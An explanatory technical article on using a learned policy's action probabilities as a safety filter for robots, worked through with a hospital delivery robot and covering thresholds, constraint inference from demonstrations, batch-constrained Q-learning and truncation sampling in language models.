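# Using a learned policy's action probabilities as a safety filter

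## What it means to block unlikely actions

A likelihood filter is a safety check for machines that choose their own actions, such as mobile robots. A model trained on the behavior of trusted people assigns a probability to every action the machine could take at a given moment, and the filter blocks any action whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The reasoning is that people who do a job well rarely do dangerous things, so an action they almost never took deserves suspicion. Reviewers can also use the same comparison to find suspicious actions in a log.

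The *state*, written s, is the information available to the machine when it chooses an action. For a hospital delivery robot, this includes its position, its speed, and its camera and range sensor readings. An *action*, a, is one of the things the machine can do next. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state, written π(a|s) and read "the probability of a given s". When the robot is halfway along a corridor with a ward door to one side, the policy might give its five available actions these probabilities: continue 0.70, slow down 0.20, wait 0.08, reverse 0.015, cut through the ward 0.005.

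Filters usually work with the natural logarithm of these numbers, the *log probability*. It is 0 for an action that is certain and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Halving a probability subtracts about 0.69 from the log probability. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a long sequence of actions is a product of many small numbers, which eventually becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A computer can still represent the sum of their logarithms.

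### Where the probabilities come from

The filter takes its probabilities from a *reference policy*, which is usually trained by imitation. The designers record a *demonstrator*, a person or system whose behaviour they trust, doing the task, and store each state with the action that followed. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and roboticists call it behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats it as the first of three foundational approaches to learning from demonstrations.

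Suppose that hospital porters steered the robot by remote control, and that the recordings contain 1,000 decisions in exactly the corridor state above. The porters continued 700 times, slowed down 200 times, waited 80 times, reversed 15 times and cut through the ward 5 times. If the decisions are independent, the log probability of the whole recording is

L(π) = 700 log π(continue) + 200 log π(slow down) + 80 log π(wait) + 15 log π(reverse) + 5 log π(ward).

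Training adjusts the five probabilities to maximize L while keeping their sum at one. At the maximum, moving a small amount of probability from one action to another can't raise L, so the slope n(a)/π(a), where n(a) is the number of times the porters took action a, must be the same for all five actions. Because the probabilities sum to one, π(a) must equal n(a)/1,000. The fitted probabilities are therefore the porters' frequencies, and the ward's 0.005 comes from five shortcuts in 1,000 decisions.

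The average log probability per decision is then −0.86. A policy that spread its probability evenly over the five actions would score −1.61. The gap, about 0.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is the KL divergence from the porters' behaviour to the even spread, which is the log ratio between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over what the porters did. Maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the porters' behaviour to the policy, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes. This is because the porters' own probabilities contribute only a constant, which training cannot change.

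Real recordings rarely contain a thousand decisions made in the same state. A neural network fills the gaps by giving similar states similar action probabilities, but the training objective is the same. In *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that drive among people, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) write this objective for a fixed set of actions as the average of −log π(a|s) over an expert driver's recorded choices. The expression has no term for harm, so entering the ward gets a probability of 0.005 whether the porters kept out because of infection rules or because the corridor was quicker.

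### The check itself

With a reference policy in hand, the filter takes three lines:

```
score   ← log π(a|s)
allowed ← (score ≥ log ε)
return "allowed" if allowed, otherwise "forbidden"
```

Here ε is an *absolute threshold*, the smallest probability an action may have. (A *relative threshold* compares the action with the most likely one in the same state.) With ε = 0.01 the cut-off is log 0.01 = −4.61, and the corridor comes out like this:

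| Action | Probability | Log probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.70 | −0.36 | allowed |
| Slow down | 0.20 | −1.61 | allowed |
| Wait | 0.08 | −2.53 | allowed |
| Reverse | 0.015 | −4.20 | allowed |
| Cut through the ward | 0.005 | −5.30 | forbidden |

Only the ward action falls below the threshold. Reversing is above it by 0.41 nats, but that margin is smaller than it looks. If the porters had reversed nine times in the thousand instead of fifteen, the filter would have stopped the robot from backing up.

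An early statement of the idea comes from a robot navigation paper, *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021). Ishida and Henriques wanted a planner to learn from example routes alone which moves were blocked by walls and obstacles. They reasoned that a threshold would separate the available actions from the unavailable ones, given "a reliable log-probability of each action being taken". They softened the comparison with a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and let the network predict a separate threshold for each state. If such a rule used the corridor's fixed ε instead, the ward would count as one-third available, because its probability is half the threshold.

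The filter depends on how reliable the policy's probabilities are. One part of reliability is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When the policy assigns an action a probability of 0.005, the demonstrator should have taken that action about once in every 200 such cases. The other part is *coverage*, the extent to which the training data include the states and actions that the filter will evaluate. A policy trained only on daytime recordings will still output probabilities for actions during the night shift. Ishida and Henriques considered the reliability of their own planners far from guaranteed, and wanted any robot that used them to have separate safety systems in hardware.

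### Training, vetoing and labelling

The same comparison turns up in three quite different jobs, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to another.

During training, blocking unlikely actions limits which actions a learner considers. A program that learns from a fixed set of recordings has to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring, and its estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for actions far from anything in the recordings. Since the learner prefers the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick the worst overestimates. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem on Atari video games. Its method trains a model to imitate the recorded behaviour, then excludes every action whose probability is not above 0.3 times that of the most likely one. The method beat all the others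 tested on nine games, although on most of them it only matched the player behind the recordings with that player's random moves removed. Actions were excluded because the recordings contained too little about them to estimate their reward reliably, not because they were dangerous.

Later work in this line has the same motive. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the absolute rule, under which an action has support when the recorded behaviour gives it a probability above ε. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which concerns a machine that oxygenates children's blood outside the body, counts records instead of using probabilities. It leaves an action with too few records at the probability clinicians gave it, instead of blocking it, and moves all the remaining probability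 to the well-recorded action with the best estimated outcome. In the corridor example, with a minimum of ten records, the ward would stay at 0.005 and the other 0.995 would go to a single action. Keeping rare actions at their old rate makes sense if rarity means only that there is little evidence about them.

The second job is the runtime veto. An *acting policy*, which may or may not be the reference policy, proposes an action, and the check determines whether the robot may carry it out. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists what control engineers require of such a safety filter: a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe by itself, and an intervention scheme that switches to the fallback when the monitor rejects the action. The three lines of pseudocode are only a monitor, because they return "forbidden" without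 specifying what the robot should do instead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that control machines, makes the related point that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

The control-theory guarantee in the *Unified Overview* holds for a system that starts in a region where the fallback can keep it safe, with a monitor that tests whether an action preserves safety. A likelihood filter tests whether the action is typical of the demonstrator. If it replaces the monitor in the same architecture, the guarantee no longer applies unless someone shows separately that typical actions are safe. Some recent designs do begin from a policy already known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for instance, caps how many times more likely an action may become under an optimised policy than under the safe one.

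The third job is labelling. An evaluator takes a record of what the robot did, computes each action's log probability and marks those below the threshold as violations. These labels may decide whether a system passes a test. Roboticists have long used related scoring rules. *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (2017) flagged an anomaly when the cumulative log likelihood of a robot arm's sensor readings dropped below a level learned from normal runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) similarly scores each recent stretch of observations and actions against a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Both methods assign labels while the robot is moving, and neither bases them on a policy's action probabilities alone. Labelling becomes circular if the evaluator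 reuses the veto's reference policy and threshold, because the evaluator will then find no violations whatever the robot did.

Vetoing and labelling are the subject from here on. The training use comes in where its methods carry over.

### Why anyone would want such a filter

The alternative to a likelihood filter is to write down what the robot must not do or collect examples of it doing so, and both are hard. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) observe that experts in many settings cannot state the constraints they follow, because these are tied to their expertise. For example, a porter who never parks in front of the resuscitation room may not think to mention this rule.

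Examples of failure are also hard to collect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that one trained policy failed in several ways when putting a square block on a peg. Sometimes the robot failed to pick up the block, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg in one direction or another. A detector trained on a few of these failures might well miss the rest, and collecting a complete set is expensive and sometimes infeasible. They therefore built their detector from successful runs only, and it found failures faster and more accurately than the earlier detectors they compared it with. *GUARD* (2026) also uses an anomaly detector, for robot hands, because it needs only the data that trained the policy and no failures or failure labels.

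These results support the strategy of learning what is normal and distrusting the rest, but they are weaker support for using action probabilities in particular. The best score in Xu and colleagues' experiments measured how unusual the robot's observations were, and the detector in *GUARD* also examines the policy's inputs. A likelihood filter instead measures how unusual the action is, given the observation. The two measures can disagree, since a robot might propose a strange action in an ordinary corridor or propose to continue as usual in a flooded one.

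### Likely, unlikely, safe and unsafe

An action can be likely or unlikely under the reference policy and, separately, safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations. The filter checks only how likely the action is.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely (allowed)** | Slowing down behind a patient on crutches | Waiting in a narrow corridor as a stretcher approaches: a *missed unsafe action* |
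| **Unlikely (forbidden)** | Entering the ward doorway to let the stretcher pass: a *false block* | Cutting through the ward while nurses treat a patient on the floor |

A false block is a safe action that the filter forbids, and a missed unsafe action is an unsafe one that it allows. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the effect of false blocks in some earlier methods, which score each step by how likely it is to belong to the expert's demonstrations and treat that score as the probability that the step is safe. A single undemonstrated step can then make a whole run count as unsafe, and agents trained this way may become very conservative. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage to its anomaly detector because not every anomaly is a failure. In this stage, a model that interprets images and text reviews each flagged deviation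 and discards the harmless ones.

*Policy Library CBF* (2026) models a realistic case in which a robot is in a narrow hospital corridor and two or three stretchers come through at 3 metres per second, taking up the usable width. The robot would block the stretchers if it stopped, and they would catch up with it if it retreated along the corridor. It can avoid them by turning into a room beside the corridor and waiting until they have passed before carrying on.

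Suppose the corridor filter is in that position, and the porters' recordings contain so few stretchers that the reference policy's probabilities barely change when one appears. The filter allows the robot to continue, slow down, wait or reverse, all of which keep it in the corridor, but blocks it from entering the ward, the only one of the five actions that would get it out. A false block is harmful here even though the robot can always stop and wait for instructions, because stopping leaves it in the stretcher's way.

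## When a low probability is evidence that an action is forbidden

The ward shortcut's probability of 0.005 may reflect an infection rule that forbids porters from entering, or only that the ward leads nowhere they want to go, which makes the action useless rather than dangerous. Some actions are rare because porters prefer an equivalent. If they always pass a parked bed on the left, passing on the right gets a low probability, although it is just as safe. Emergency braking is rare because people seldom step in front of the robot. Sometimes the reference policy gives an action a low probability only because its training data contained nothing like the current state. Of these reasons, only the infection rule concerns safety, but the filter blocks the action in every case.

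The filter can forbid a necessary action in a rare situation if the policy can't tell that situation apart from ordinary ones, as with the stretchers in the corridor. Suppose a person steps out in 3 of every 1,000 moments in the corridor, and the porters brake hard every time this happens and never otherwise. A policy that recognises the person would give braking a probability of 1 in those three moments, but one that can't would average over both kinds of moment and always give braking a probability of 0.003 × 1 + 0.997 × 0 = 0.003. With ε = 0.01, the filter would then forbid braking even when a person steps out.

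### Unsafe habits

The opposite error happens when the demonstrators routinely do something dangerous. Say the corridor state lies just before a blind corner, where porters ought to slow down but continue at full speed 70% of the time. An absolute threshold would have to exceed 0.70 to block "continue", and it would then also forbid the other four actions, which are all less likely. A relative threshold can't block "continue", because the most likely action always passes a comparison with itself. More recordings don't help, because they only make the estimate of 0.70 more precise.

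Checking the recordings for accidents may not expose the habit either. If taking this corner at full speed causes a collision once in 10,000 passes, the probability that 1,000 recorded passes contain no collision is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90.

People also break rules for good reasons. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. If the recorded state doesn't show the emergency, the reference policy learns only that people sometimes speed. To stop a common unsafe action, the builder needs another source of information about harm, such as a written rule or a learned harm predictor.

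### Comparing demonstrations with a reward-only model

One way to tell whether a rare action is forbidden or just not worth doing uses a *reward*, a number that measures how well a trip serves its purpose, such as minus the travel time. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) predict what an agent would do to earn a high reward if no further rules applied. They then look for predicted behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations.

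Their prediction covers whole trips. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions on one trip, and R(ξ) is its total reward. The model, which they take from earlier work on inferring rewards, is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z if ξ is possible, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strictly the agent pursues the reward. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best trajectory. The formula is exact only where each action has a single certain outcome.

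Suppose the robot can reach the pharmacy by a shortcut through the ward, by any of three corridor routes, or through the basement. Let the reward be minus the travel time in minutes, and let β = 1. None of the 20 recorded trips used the ward or the basement.

| Route | Time | exp(R), relative to a corridor route | Predicted share | Chance that 20 trips all avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward shortcut | 2.3 min | 2.01 | 40% | 0.00004 |
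| Each corridor route | 3 min | 1 | 20% | (used) |
| Basement | 6 min | 0.05 | 1% | 0.82 |

The last column is 0.6^20 for the ward and 0.99^20 for the basement. If porters cared only about time, they would almost never make 20 trips without taking the ward shortcut, so something probably keeps them out of the ward. They would usually make 20 trips without using the basement anyway, so its absence is almost no evidence of a rule.

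The rule for choosing constraints follows from the same arithmetic. A constraint C makes some trajectories impossible. If those trajectories held a share p of the predicted probability, Z shrinks to (1 − p)Z, and every remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times more likely. With N independent demonstrations that all obey C, the probability of the whole recording rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N. But if even one demonstration violates C, that probability drops to zero. The best constraint therefore removes as much predicted probability as possible without touching a demonstration:

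C* = the C that maximises P(trajectories ruled out by C), provided that C rules out no demonstration.

The 20 recorded trips are about 27,000 times more likely if the ward is forbidden than if it is allowed, and 1.2 times more likely if the basement is forbidden than if it is allowed. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally probable beforehand, but a builder who thinks that only one route in 100 is off limits can multiply prior odds of 1 to 99 by each factor. This gives a probability above 99% that the ward is forbidden and about 1% that the basement is.

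A reference policy fitted to the same 20 trips doesn't capture this difference. It gives both routes a probability of zero, or the same small number if its designer smooths the estimates, so a log-probability threshold forbids both. If a burst pipe closes the corridors, the filter will still block the basement route.

In Scobee and Sastry's method, if any set of state-action pairs may count as a constraint, the likelihood is highest when everything absent from the demonstrations is forbidden. A bare filter with a tiny threshold does the same in the recorded states if its reference policy is fitted by counting. To avoid forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry consider constraints on one state, action or feature (such as "wet floor") at a time, add the constraint that removes the most predicted probability, and recompute the predictions. They stop when another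 constraint barely brings the predicted trips closer to the recorded ones, as measured by KL divergence.

### How well the comparison works

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it selected were real, but it missed some. One missed constraint forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. Almost no agent heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. A likelihood filter would have blocked the move. The missed constraint matters if someone later gives the robot a goal in the top-left corner, because the move would then be useful and the inferred constraints would allow it.

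With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lax stopping rule, the method matched the demonstrations closely but chose many constraints that did not exist. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had first learned a reward from people crossing the same room when it was empty. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free.

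The comparison separates forbidden actions from useless ones, but it can misclassify a harmless preference as a rule. In the parked bed example, if passing on the left and on the right take equally long, a model that considers only these two options gives each a probability of 0.5. If all 20 porters pass on the left out of habit, the chance of that under the model is 0.5^20, about one in a million, and the method will classify passing on the right as forbidden. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent. If one supervisor taught every porter to keep left, the 20 trips are closer to a single observation.

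### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method checks candidate constraints one by one and requires a model of how each action changes the state, which is practical on a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network. In its example, an agent can cross either of two bridges and earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, and the simulator used for training has no lion. The expert takes the slower upper bridge, and the learner has to infer that the lower one is off limits.

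The network outputs a number ζ(s,a) between 0 and 1, close to 1 if action a appears to be permitted in state s. Training alternates between two steps. First, a learner finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as forbidden. Then the designers adjust the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇log ζ over the expert's trips) − (average of ∇log ζ over the learner's trips).

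This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. Where both go equally often, the two terms cancel. An extra penalty favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour.

In the hospital, the learner would begin by cutting through the ward, because that is fastest. The recorded porters never do this, so the network lowers ζ for the ward, and in the next round the learner takes the corridor, as the porters do. The learner never has much reason to try the basement, so training does little to lower ζ there. A likelihood filter is built without checking what a reward-seeking agent would have tried. Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

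A value of ζ = 0.9 could be based on two demonstrations or two thousand. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory, a network estimates a beta distribution over how feasible the trajectory is (in the paper's driving example, the fraction of people who would call it safe). The distribution's two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against feasibility. At 90% confidence, the method uses the value that the true feasibility has a 90% chance of exceeding.

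If two demonstrations count fully in favour of a trajectory and none against, this cautious value is 0.1^(1/3), or 0.46. With 20 it is 0.1^(1/21), or 0.90. The constraints are therefore strict when there is little data and relax as more is collected. The method also gives a rule for when to stop collecting data. If the best policy under the strict constraint earns too little reward, the builder should record more demonstrations. This caution causes false blocks, but the builder can see when they come from having too few demonstrations.

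### When a rule and a preference fit the same demonstrations

All of these methods depend on knowing the reward. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the porters were also collecting linen from rooms along the corridor, then saving time was not their only goal, the predicted 40% for the ward was wrong, and the inferred rule may not exist.

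Even with the right reward, several constraints can explain the same recordings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason, and gives an example, slightly simplified here, of why the choice of explanation matters. The shortest path earns a reward of 10 and the second shortest earns 9, yet the expert always takes the second. The expert may be following a rule against the shortest path, or may dislike it enough to lower its value by 1.5, to 8.5. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, an agent that learned the rule still takes that path, while one that learned the dislike switches to the shortest. We can't tell from the original recordings which agent is right. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines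 whether constraints can be folded into the reward, and finds a trade-off between the simplicity of doing so and how well the result carries over to new environments.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) says that assuming a known reward is often unrealistic, and proves a safety guarantee for a method that doesn't need one. The method only allows policies whose average behaviour is a mixture of the safe demonstrations' averages. If every demonstration keeps some total, such as time spent near patients, below a limit, then so does every mixture. The guarantee comes from staying within what the demonstrators showed, so it doesn't explain why they avoided the rest. In that respect the method resembles a likelihood filter, though it judges average behaviour instead of single actions.

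The demonstrations must also respect the constraint, but people sometimes violate it. If five of 1,000 recorded trips cut through the ward, Scobee and Sastry's method can't infer a rule against the ward, even though its model predicted about 400 such trips. The bare filter does better here because it blocks trips through the ward, which have a probability of 0.005.

*Soft constraints* avoid the all-or-nothing result. Gaurav and colleagues require a limit to hold on average instead of on every trip, and Glazier and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. In the pharmacy example, five shortcuts in 1,000 trips correspond to a penalty of about 4.9, so the porters act as if entering the ward added 4.9 minutes to the trip. The penalty is more informative than the probability of 0.005 because it accounts for how tempting the shortcut was, but we still can't tell from it whether the five porters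 were careless or were answering an emergency.

Safe demonstrations also can't distinguish a failure from the states that make it inevitable, because they contain neither. A careful driver, for example, avoids hitting a tree and also avoids every combination of position and speed from which hitting it is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers every state from which failure can no longer be avoided, not only the failures themselves.

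That set depends on the robot. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop, so the learned constraint rules out being closer than a metre to a wall at that speed. A heavier robot that brakes half as hard needs two metres. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the old constraint would still permit it to move at 2 metres per second, although it could no longer avoid a crash. A reference policy trained on the lighter robot has the same flaw, because it learned when porters brake from data on a robot that stops sooner.

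Recent work relaxes some of these requirements. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the machine moves, then uses that model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. The method treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour because the expert passed them up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already combined safe demonstrations with inferred unsafe trajectories, but Zhang and colleagues do so without knowing the machine's dynamics or the form of the constraint in advance. Their main setting still assumes a known reward and an expert who obeys the constraint, and they note that existing inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods offer few guarantees of recovering the right constraint.

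### Questions to answer before relying on rarity

Someone using a plain likelihood filter doesn't need to run any of these algorithms, but does need answers to the questions that motivated them.

- How often would a person doing this task take the action if no rule stood in the way? When N independent demonstrations never contain an action, its absence is surprising at the 5% level only if the expected share is above roughly 3/N. With 1,000 demonstrations, that means an action people would otherwise take at least three times in 1,000.
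- Is there a harmless reason for avoiding it, such as habit, training or a second errand? The demonstrators may be able to say. A porter who wouldn't think to mention the resuscitation room can probably still explain, when asked, why nobody parks there.
- Which of the most common actions are unsafe? Someone who knows the hazards should review the likeliest action in each type of situation, since no useful threshold will block it.
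- Did anyone break a rule in the recordings, and was there a good reason? If so, the state needs to include that reason, or the policy will treat emergency behaviour as an ordinary variation.
- Will the filter run on the same machine, doing the same task? A new goal can make a formerly useless action attractive, and a heavier load can make a formerly safe one dangerous, while the reference policy's probabilities stay as they were.

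## Computing an action's likelihood and writing the blocking rule

A builder who expects rarity to be informative next has to decide whose probabilities the filter reads. Suppose first that one policy both proposes the actions and supplies the scores. A robot that samples its corridor actions from the reference policy picks the ward shortcut five times in 1,000, so a filter with ε = 0.01 stops only 0.5% of its proposals. In general, if μ is the acting policy and π the reference policy,

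share blocked in state s = the sum of μ(a|s) over all actions with π(a|s) < ε.

When μ and π are the same, each blocked action adds less than ε to this sum, so with five actions and ε = 0.01 the share stays below 5%. A route planner that optimizes only for travel time might propose the ward every time, and the same filter would then block every proposal. The filter therefore has the most effect when a planner or a different policy proposes the actions.

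Filtering a policy's own samples is more useful when there are thousands of options. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. If 49,900 nonsensical tokens have one chance in a million each, the model still picks one of them about once in 20 tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why models give such tokens any probability. The training penalty for a recorded word is −log of its probability, which grows without limit near zero, so a model learns to spread a little probability over every word. In their demonstration, a simple model that did this produced gibberish soon after it sampled a word that never appeared in that context in its training text. The next context was then new as well, so its probabilities came mostly from this spreading.

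The reference policy also has to stay fixed. If the designers keep training the robot for speed until its policy gives the shortcut through the ward a probability of 0.9, a filter that uses the updated policy will allow it. The filter needs a frozen copy of the policy from before that training.

### Reading the score

For a fixed list of actions, the network outputs one number z(a) per action, called a *logit*. The log probability is

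log π(a|s) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Many programs first divide the logits by a *temperature* T. At T = 1 the result is the distribution that training fitted, and higher temperatures flatten it. In an example from *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.4981 at T = 1 and 0.0003 at T = 5, so a threshold of 0.01 would accept the right answer at T = 1 but reject it at T = 5. In the corridor example, T = 2 causes the opposite error by raising the ward's probability from 0.005 to 0.040, which is above the threshold. The filter should therefore use T = 1 unless a calibration test supports another value, even if the acting policy samples at a higher temperature.

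### Absolute and relative rules

With the log probabilities in hand, the two rules differ by one term:

```
absolute:  allowed ← log π(a|s) ≥ log ε
relative:  allowed ← log π(a|s) − max over b of log π(b|s) ≥ log τ
```

| Action | Probability | Ratio to "continue" | ε = 0.01 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.70 | 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Slow down | 0.20 | 0.286 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
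| Wait | 0.08 | 0.114 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Reverse | 0.015 | 0.021 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Cut through the ward | 0.005 | 0.007 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The ratio compares two actions under one policy, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* caps the ratio between two policies' probabilities. In this state, τ = 0.3 has the same effect as an absolute threshold of 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21. The probability of slowing down is just below that threshold, so the filter blocks it and allows the robot only to continue at full speed.

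A relative rule always allows the most likely action, and it allows every action when the policy is uniform. An absolute rule with threshold ε can block every action, since at most 1/ε actions can have a probability of ε or more. For example, if the robot chooses among 200 equally likely headings, each has a probability of 0.005, so ε = 0.01 blocks them all and the robot needs a fallback.

Hewitt and colleagues found that both relative and absolute thresholds can fail in GPT-2, an early language model. After "Donald" at the start of a document, the larger GPT-2 model they used gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. The alternatives share the other 0.04, so none is more than 0.042 times as likely as "Trump", and a relative threshold of 0.05 would remove them all. After "The", more than ten thousand words are reasonable, so at least one must have a probability below 0.0001. An absolute threshold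 that kept them all would be impractically small.

Their remedy, η-sampling, keeps a word whose probability exceeds

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h)).

h is the *entropy*, the average of −log π under the policy itself, which is large when the probability is spread widely. In the corridor h is 0.86, so with ε = 0.01 the second term is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 and the absolute threshold of 0.01 applies. With 200 equal headings, exp(−h) is 0.005, so the threshold falls to 0.0005 and all the headings pass. The rule removes a word only if it fails both tests. This suits text, where wrongly removing a word makes the writing duller. A safety filter could instead forbid an action that fails either test. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, this stricter rule would also stop the robot from reversing, and it could again leave no action.

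### What an absolute threshold can prove

An absolute threshold can block every action the demonstrators never take, if the model's errors are small enough. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives the condition for text, and the same argument applies to actions. Let p(a) be the demonstrators' true probability of taking action a, and suppose that the model underestimates log p(a) by at most δ for every action they take. The model then assigns each of those actions a probability of at least p(a) × exp(−δ). Since the p(a) sum to one, their total probability under the model is at least exp(−δ). That leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for all the actions the demonstrators never take, so a threshold above 1 − exp(−δ) blocks every one of them.

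For δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.00995, so ε = 0.01 is just enough. This δ requires that the model never underestimate the probability of a demonstrated action by more than about 1%, even for actions that porters take only a few times in a thousand. If the error can reach δ = 0.1, the bound rises to 0.095, and a threshold that high also forbids waiting and reversing. Even with a high enough threshold, the proof covers actions that porters never take, and some of those may be safe.

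### Batch-constrained Q-learning

The relative rule in Fujimoto and colleagues' Atari study belongs to a method called discrete batch-constrained Q-learning. It trains two models on the same recordings. The first, G(a|s), is an ordinary imitation model of the recorded behaviour. The second, Q(s,a), estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The method then chooses

the action with the largest Q(s,a), among those with G(a|s) / max G(·|s) > τ.

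Suppose the corridor estimates are 12 for the ward, 9 for slowing down, 8 for continuing, 5 for waiting and 2 for reversing, and that the 12 is a wild guess from five records. With τ = 0 every action is available and the method is ordinary Q-learning, which takes the ward. With τ = 0.1 it slows down, and with τ = 0.3 it has to continue. At τ = 1 it simply imitates the most common action. (A program needs "at least" instead of "more than" for this last case, because the top action's ratio is exactly 1.)

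The same restriction applies during training. The learner updates each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best *allowed* action in the next state. Without the restriction, the ward's mistaken 12 would raise the estimates for every state from which the robot can reach that part of the corridor. The restriction exists to stop errors from spreading this way. Fujimoto and colleagues measured only game scores, not whether the excluded moves were harmful.

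The recordings cover 10 million steps of play by a game-playing network that had already trained for 10 million steps. In 80% of the recorded episodes, the network made a random move 20% of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. Each competing method was trained on these recordings three times per game. The standard methods generally scored below the noisy network that made the recordings, and the methods with the best scores were also the ones whose value estimates stayed stable.

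The design helps explain why the winning method mostly just matched the player without its random moves. In a game with six actions, a player that moves at random 20% of the time makes its preferred move with probability 0.8 + 0.2/6 = 0.833 and each other move with probability 0.033. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.04, far below τ = 0.3, so a perfect imitation model would allow only the preferred move in every state. The value estimates could therefore affect the choice only in states where the imitation model was unsure which move the player preferred.

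A builder can't just copy the 0.3 threshold either. Fujimoto and colleagues penalised large logits in the imitation model, which brings the logits closer together and the ratios closer to 1. The same threshold would probably be stricter on a network trained without that penalty.

### A learned threshold for available moves

Ishida and Henriques' navigation planner comes closer to physical safety, because the moves it is meant to rule out are collisions. It addresses a weakness in the value iteration network, an earlier design that allows every move everywhere and has to learn low rewards for walls. After training one of these networks on 4,000 mazes, they found that in 24.6% of states at least one move into a wall scored as high as a legal move, or higher. The figure for their own planner was 1.6%, but that planner also models motion differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole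 improvement.

If the threshold is a fixed log ε, their sigmoid score for how available a move is simplifies to

availability = π(a|s) / (π(a|s) + ε).

With ε = 0.01, continuing has an availability of 0.99, reversing 0.6, and the ward one third. To score a move, the planner multiplies the value of what follows by the move's availability, then subtracts the failure penalty multiplied by one minus the availability. If the ward leads to a future worth 12 and the failure penalty is 3, the ward scores 12/3 − 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is higher than the score of a fully available action worth 1. A soft threshold lets the network learn from examples, because small changes in the score produce small changes in the plan. A runtime veto, however, needs a hard cut-off after the soft threshold.

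### The same rule in text generation

The relative rule can also be used to limit which words a language model writes. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) calls this *min-p* sampling and suggests a ratio between 0.05 and 0.1. After removing the words below the cut-off, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and samples from them.

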